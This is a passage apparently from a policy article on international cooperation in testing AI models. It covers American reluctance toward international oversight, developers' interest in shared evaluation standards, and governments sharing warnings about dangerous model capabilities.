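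American reluctance is harder to overcome, but it is narrower than Trump's speech suggests. The United States remains in the international network, tested Kimi K3 jointly with Britain and reportedly dropped its September request to developers. Washington evidently accepts technical cooperation when it expects to benefit and is free to leave. It is therefore much more likely to join an agreement to exchange test methods and warnings than one that gives an international body power over American companies.

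Developers may also want some cooperation, because repeating tests for different countries takes time. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* argues that standard evaluations could make it cheaper to operate across borders, even if some countries required them and others left them voluntary. CEPA reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI has called for a standard-setting forum led by the United States, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supports an American standards body. Companies would presumably also want a large say in writing any shared tests.

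Even rival governments have an interest in sharing some warnings about AI models. Bradley can imagine governments warning China if a model could help somebody build a biological weapon, because an outbreak would threaten every country. Such a warning is plausible for a rare and extreme danger, but much less likely for a cyber capability that one government might want to use against another.

Without US permission, a coalition of other countries could begin by testing open-weight models, testing in local languages and agreeing on a common scale for incidents. It would still lack early access to the most capable closed models, but its members would gain evaluators who could use that access if the United States later offered it.
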